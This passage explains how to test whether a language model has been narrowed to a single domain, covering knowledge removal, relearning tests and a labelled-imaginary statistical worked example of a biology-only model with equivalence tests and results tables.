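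Suppression even has some advantages there, because the developer can reverse it or apply it to some users and not others. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents this flexibility as GRAM's main advantage. With four modules, one for each sensitive subject, a single training run gives 16 configurations, so a vetted laboratory could have virology switched on while the public has it off. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, including in a relearning test. These results are early, and Anthropic measured how well the models predict text, not whether they can do useful work.

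A developer can remove a model's knowledge of a domain and still teach it to decline questions about that domain. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the ones with token filtering learned to do so better than the unfiltered model. This weakens one argument for withholding knowledge instead of removing it, which is that a model that still recognizes a legal question can decline it politely, whereas an ignorant one might invent an answer.

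Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and change them, and the developer can neither monitor the changes nor recall the copies. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that a model had only suppressed, so a low score in law or virology is poor protection by itself. A developer who claims the knowledge is gone should support the claim with a relearning test that compares the model with one that never had the knowledge.

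Removal also leaves some risk, because someone with enough good text can teach the subject again. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 305 million tokens isn't much training, and that whoever can run the first hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the shortage of good text to be the real obstacle. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Text on ordinary excluded subjects is easier to find. For example, anyone can use law textbooks to teach a biology model contract law again.

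## A worked test of a biology-only model

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is useful only for biology. The developer starts with a general 8-billion-parameter model, prunes it using biology text, and fine-tunes it to answer biology questions and decline questions on history, economics, computer science, nutrition and clinical medicine. This model and all the scores and question counts given for it below are imaginary.

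### Fixing the claim

"It only knows biology" is too vague to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group that includes the US, the EU and Japan, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything and to measure its components separately. The tester therefore writes down three requirements:

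1. In biology, the scoped model scores less than 3 percentage points below the original.
2. In each supporting skill, the same limit applies.
3. In each excluded group, the model declines or guesses, so its score is within 5 points of chance (between 20% and 30%).

The tester gives a declined question zero in biology and the supporting skills, because the user needed an answer. In an excluded group, a declined question gets a quarter of a mark, the average score for a blind guess. Suppose a model declines half the law questions and gets 60% of the others right. If declined questions got zero, it would score 30%, close to the 25% expected by chance, and the leakage would be easy to miss. With the quarter marks, it scores 42.5%.

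The limits also need a justification. If the original model scored 65% in an excluded subject, a narrowed model that scores 30% keeps an eighth of the original's advantage over guessing, which this developer is willing to accept. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) defends a 5-point limit similarly, by comparing it with gaps of 30 to 48 points between groups of models, and also reports results for limits of 3 and 7 points. A limit has to be smaller than any effect the tester would worry about. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges that its 5% limit equals the smallest effect predicted by the explanation it argued against, so passing the test doesn't rule out that effect.

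### Sorting the questions

| Role | Subjects | Part in the scoping |
|---|---|---|
| Target | High school and college biology, anatomy, medical genetics, virology | Answered |
| Supporting | Elementary mathematics, statistics, laboratory chemistry | None |
| Near | Nutrition, clinical knowledge | Declined |
| Near | All other chemistry | Held out |
| Far | History, economics, computer science | Declined |
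| Far | Law, world religions, philosophy | Held out |

Before anyone runs the model, two people separate the questions on laboratory chemistry, which biologists need, from the other chemistry questions. The tester drops questions with known errors. If a group then has too few MMLU questions, the tester adds new ones in the same format.

Chemistry is the only near domain held out, so this test can reveal a failure to generalize to near domains but can't establish success across all of them. Leave-one-domain-out testing would provide more evidence but would require scoping the model several times.

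A shortened benchmark saves time but may misjudge a scoped model, depending on how its questions were chosen. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates a model's MMLU accuracy from 100 well-chosen questions, with an average error below 2 points. One way of choosing them relies on patterns in which questions earlier models got right together. The paper warns that this method can be unreliable for a model specialized to a domain, and scoping is meant to break those patterns.

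### Choosing the comparisons

The tester runs the original model to measure how much ability there was to lose, then runs it again with a system prompt telling it to answer only biology questions. Prompting is the simplest way to scope a model, so if the prompted model does as well as the pruned and fine-tuned one, the training was unnecessary. Delcourt and colleagues included both comparisons in their experiment.

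The third comparison sets a floor for the scores. A model with random weights should score about 25%, and any other result suggests a fault in the scoring program. But such a model can't use the fact that the correct option is often the longest. A small trained model might, so it makes a better floor, although it may also have learned a few of the answers. Here the tester uses a small general model, and its scores of 25% to 27% suggest that 25% is about the right floor for these questions.

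The tester should also check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. The earlier method it adapts also included cases with a known effect. For the biology model, the tester could compare two runs of the original, then compare the original with a copy after deliberately spoiling the copy's answers to 10% of the questions. If the test detects a difference in the first comparison or misses the one in the second, it isn't ready to use.

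### What to record

For each model and question, the tester saves the question number, the reply, whether the model declined, the letter it chose, and whether that letter was correct. The question number is easy to forget, but it is needed for a test that compares results question by question. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept its individual results but didn't link them across conditions, so such a test was no longer possible.

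The same program must score every model. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to math problems, and the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. A difference that large could easily be mistaken for an effect of narrowing a model to one domain.

The tester also writes 200 questions without answer options, 50 each in biology, arithmetic, chemistry and law. That is too few to measure a small change, but enough to check whether a large one depends on the multiple-choice format.

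### Error bars

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 25% accuracy, 100 questions give an interval of about ±8.5 points, and 2,000 questions give about ±1.9. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for right-or-wrong scores and suggests printing the number of questions and the standard error beside each score. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which holds only approximately for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known accuracies and found that with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

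The problem is most obvious when accuracy is near zero. If the scoped model gets one of 50 law questions right without options, the formula gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though accuracy can't be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. They also advise treating each part of a large benchmark separately, so MMLU's total size doesn't justify using the simple formula for one small subject.

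Confidence intervals should be wider when questions are related. If eight history questions refer to the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all eight wrong, so they provide less evidence than eight unrelated questions. Miller calls such a group a cluster and found that allowing for clusters made the standard error on one reading test three times as large. Asking each question four times with its options in a different order also creates clusters, so the tester has to count those four answers as one question.

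An interval also depends on what the score represents. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger set of questions like them. Accuracy on the larger set is less certain, because another sample of questions might have been harder. A claim about a model's knowledge of biology concerns the larger set, and the formula above treats the benchmark questions as a sample from it.

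### Showing that a score is at chance

Suppose the model gets 31 of 100 nutrition questions right. The 95% interval is 22% to 40%, so the score is not significantly above the 25% expected from guessing. This doesn't show that the model is guessing, because the interval also includes 40%. If the original model scored 65%, a true score of 40% would mean that more than a third of its advantage over chance had survived. A smaller test makes it easier to wrongly conclude that the model is guessing, since with few enough questions almost no score is significantly above chance.

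Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result can't show that an effect is absent, because the test may have been too weak to detect it. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero either. A tester can, however, reject every effect large enough to matter. For the biology model, the equivalence test works like this:

1. Before seeing any scores, set the limits at 20% and 30%.
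2. Calculate a 90% interval for the model's score.
3. If the whole interval is between 20% and 30%, conclude that the score is at chance to within 5 points.
4. If the whole interval is above 30%, conclude that the subject leaks.
5. If the interval crosses a limit, conclude nothing yet, and add questions.

The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and each allows a 5% risk of error. The lower limit matters too, since a model that avoids the right answers would score below it.

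With 100 questions, even a model that scores exactly 25% has an interval of about ±7 points, so it can't pass. By Lakens's formula, a model that guesses at random needs about 640 questions for an 80% chance of passing. A limit of 3 points would raise this to about 1,780. Most single MMLU subjects are therefore too small for this test, so the tester has to combine subjects or find more questions.

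The tester must choose the limits before seeing the scores. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the narrowest limit its data would pass instead of choosing one. This is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that such a figure only shows which effects the data exclude. The tester must still judge whether the remaining effects are small enough to ignore.

### Comparing models on the same questions

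The biology requirement compares two models. If both answer the same questions, the tester can ignore every question on which both are right or both are wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the original model gets right and *c* the number that only the scoped model gets right. The change in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\text{change} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

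On 1,000 biology questions, the original model gets 720 right and the scoped model 715. The scoped model misses 65 questions that the original got right and correctly answers 60 that the original missed. The change is −0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −2.3 to +1.3, so the scoped model meets the 3-point requirement. If the tester had treated the two scores as separate samples, the interval would have run from −3.8 to +2.8 and the model would have failed.

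The 125 changed answers are worth reporting beside the half-point difference. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases and found that the typical share of changed answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 128 of the 145 cases where accuracy was identical, the two models got different questions right. A biology model that got worse at genetics and better at ecology could therefore have the same overall accuracy as before.

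Singh also calculates how many questions such a comparison needs. On MMLU, compression typically changed whether an answer was right on 14% of questions. At that rate, 962 questions are enough for a 3-point limit and 2,164 for a 2-point limit. These figures give a single one-sided test an 80% chance of passing, which suits a developer who only wants to exclude a loss. Excluding a gain as well requires a second test, and the chance that both pass is only about 60%. Lakens's formula accounts for both tests and requires about 1,330 questions for the 3-point limit. A scoped model may change more answers than a compressed one, in which case the comparison would need more questions.

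### Testing many subjects

A model that guesses gets 34 or more of 100 questions right about 3% of the time. If the tester checks 20 excluded subjects with 100 questions each, the chance that at least one score reaches 34 is over 40%. A tester who treats any such score as leakage will therefore often report leakage when the model is only guessing.

Holm's correction is a simple remedy. The tester sorts the results by *p*-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if the model were guessing. With 20 subjects, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one misses its threshold. A subject with 34 correct answers wouldn't count as a discovery, because its *p*-value is about 0.03, far above 0.0025. Its interval also reaches well above 30%, so the result wouldn't count as chance-level either.

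The overall claim for the third requirement needs no correction for multiple tests, because every excluded group has to pass. A model that leaks in one group can meet the requirement only if that group's test passes it by mistake, and the risk of that is already at most 5%. But if the tester picks out the groups that passed and makes a claim about each, the errors can accumulate again. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, applies Holm's correction to equivalence tests on 12 models. All 12 passed with a 10-point limit, including four that showed detectable differences between the languages of up to 4.8 points.

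### The results

The last column gives intervals for the change from the original model in the first three groups and for the scoped model's score in the others.

| Group | Questions | Small model | Original | Prompt only | Scoped | Declined by scoped model | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (target) | 1,000 | 27.0% | 72.0% | 71.0% | 71.5% | 1% | −2.3 to +1.3 |
| Arithmetic (supporting) | 400 | 25.0% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 2% | −14.7 to −7.3 |
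| Statistics and laboratory chemistry (supporting) | 400 | 25.0% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 53.5% | 2% | −4.6 to +1.6 |
| Nutrition and clinical knowledge (near) | 700 | 27.0% | 66.0% | 49.6% | 25.9% | 60% | 24.1% to 27.6% |
| Other chemistry (near, held out) | 700 | 26.0% | 54.0% | 45.3% | 39.0% | 20% | 36.2% to 41.8% |
| History, economics, computer science (far) | 2,000 | 26.0% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 25.2% | 80% | 24.5% to 25.9% |
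| Law (far, held out) | 2,000 | 25.0% | 52.0% | 30.4% | 25.7% | 30% | 24.4% to 27.0% |
| Religion and philosophy (far, held out) | 800 | 27.0% | 68.0% | 33.6% | 26.3% | 25% | 24.0% to 28.5% |
| All questions | 8,000 | 26.0% | 61.1% | 42.0% | 35.1% | | |

A perfectly scoped model would match the original in the first three groups and score 25% in the rest, for an overall average of 34.1%. The scoped model averages 35.1%, one point higher, compared with 42.0% for the prompt alone. Judged by this average alone, the scoping appears to have succeeded.

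The excluded groups average 27.1%, well within the limits. The average for the groups to keep falls from 65.6% to 62.5%, which is slightly more than the developer wanted to lose but looks like a mild loss spread across all of them.

Almost all of the loss is in arithmetic, which fell by 11 points. Chemistry, which was meant to be excluded, is 14 points above chance. The overall average hid both faults because they shift it in opposite directions. Compared with perfect scoping, the model lost 55 marks in the groups to keep and gained 132 in the excluded groups, 98 of them in chemistry, for a net gain of 77 marks out of 8,000.

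On chemistry questions, the model kept 0.48 of its advantage over guessing, calculated with the retained-ability formula. It declined 60% of the nutrition and clinical questions but only 20% of the chemistry ones, so its training to decline questions in near domains mostly didn't carry over to chemistry. The prompt alone had lowered chemistry accuracy to 45.3%, and pruning and fine-tuning lowered it only about six points more.

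The true leakage is probably larger. The model gives the correct letter the highest probability of the four on 71 of the 140 chemistry questions it declined. It does so on 156 of the 600 law questions it declined, about what guessing would give. Damaged arithmetic may also hide some chemistry knowledge. One problem in Li and colleagues' science collection starts with 49 grams of potassium chlorate and requires calculating how much oxygen it releases. A model could know the reaction and still get the amount wrong, so repairing the arithmetic might raise the chemistry score.

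For the loss in arithmetic, the diagnostic table suggests checking whether the model favors one answer letter or has a problem with the format. No letter accounts for more than 27% of the model's answers in any group, and the model did well on biology questions in the same format. When the questions are asked without options, arithmetic still falls from 32 correct answers out of 50 to 22, so the loss is not specific to multiple choice.

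Sixty of the biology questions, such as the one on Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, need a calculation. The original model got 39 of them right and the scoped model got 30. The tester thought of this comparison only after seeing the arithmetic score, so the result is a reason to write more such questions but not yet a finding. It does suggest how the overall biology score could hold steady while the model became worse at a part of biology.

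The score on statistics and laboratory chemistry fell by 1.5 points, with an interval from a 4.6-point loss to a 1.6-point gain. The test hasn't shown any damage, but it also hasn't ruled out a loss larger than the permitted 3 points. Lakens calls such a result undetermined. The test needs more questions, and the report should list this result separately from the passes and failures.

The far held-out domains, law, religion and philosophy, all pass. If the limits were set 3 points from chance, law would still pass, but religion and philosophy would become undetermined. The model declines only 30% of the law questions and guesses at the others. Of the 50 law questions without options, it declines 14, answers 35 incorrectly and gets one right. This meets the third requirement as written, but a company deploying the model to customers may well prefer the prompted version, which declines far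 more often.

### The claim the data justify

The developer can't claim to have a biology-only model. The data justify a narrower statement:

On four-option exam questions in English, the scoped model scored less than 3 points below the original in biology. Scoping used no examples from law, religion or philosophy, and in these subjects the model declined or guessed, scoring within 5 points of chance. It did the same in the subjects it was trained to decline. Scoping also used no chemistry examples, but the model kept about half of the original's advantage over guessing in that subject. Its arithmetic score fell by about 11 points. The results for statistics and laboratory chemistry were inconclusive.

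The statement describes only the model's scores. Showing that the model has lost its knowledge of law would take a relearning test. The tester used no prompts written to get around the restriction, so the statement doesn't cover them.

A reader can check such a statement only if the developer publishes the limits and the result for every question. Singh looked at 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. No claim came with a limit stated in advance or with question-by-question results for the tasks it relied on.

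The obvious fix is to add chemistry to the declined examples and arithmetic to the answered ones. Chemistry would then no longer be held out, so the developer would have to keep another near domain, such as psychology, out of the training from the start.
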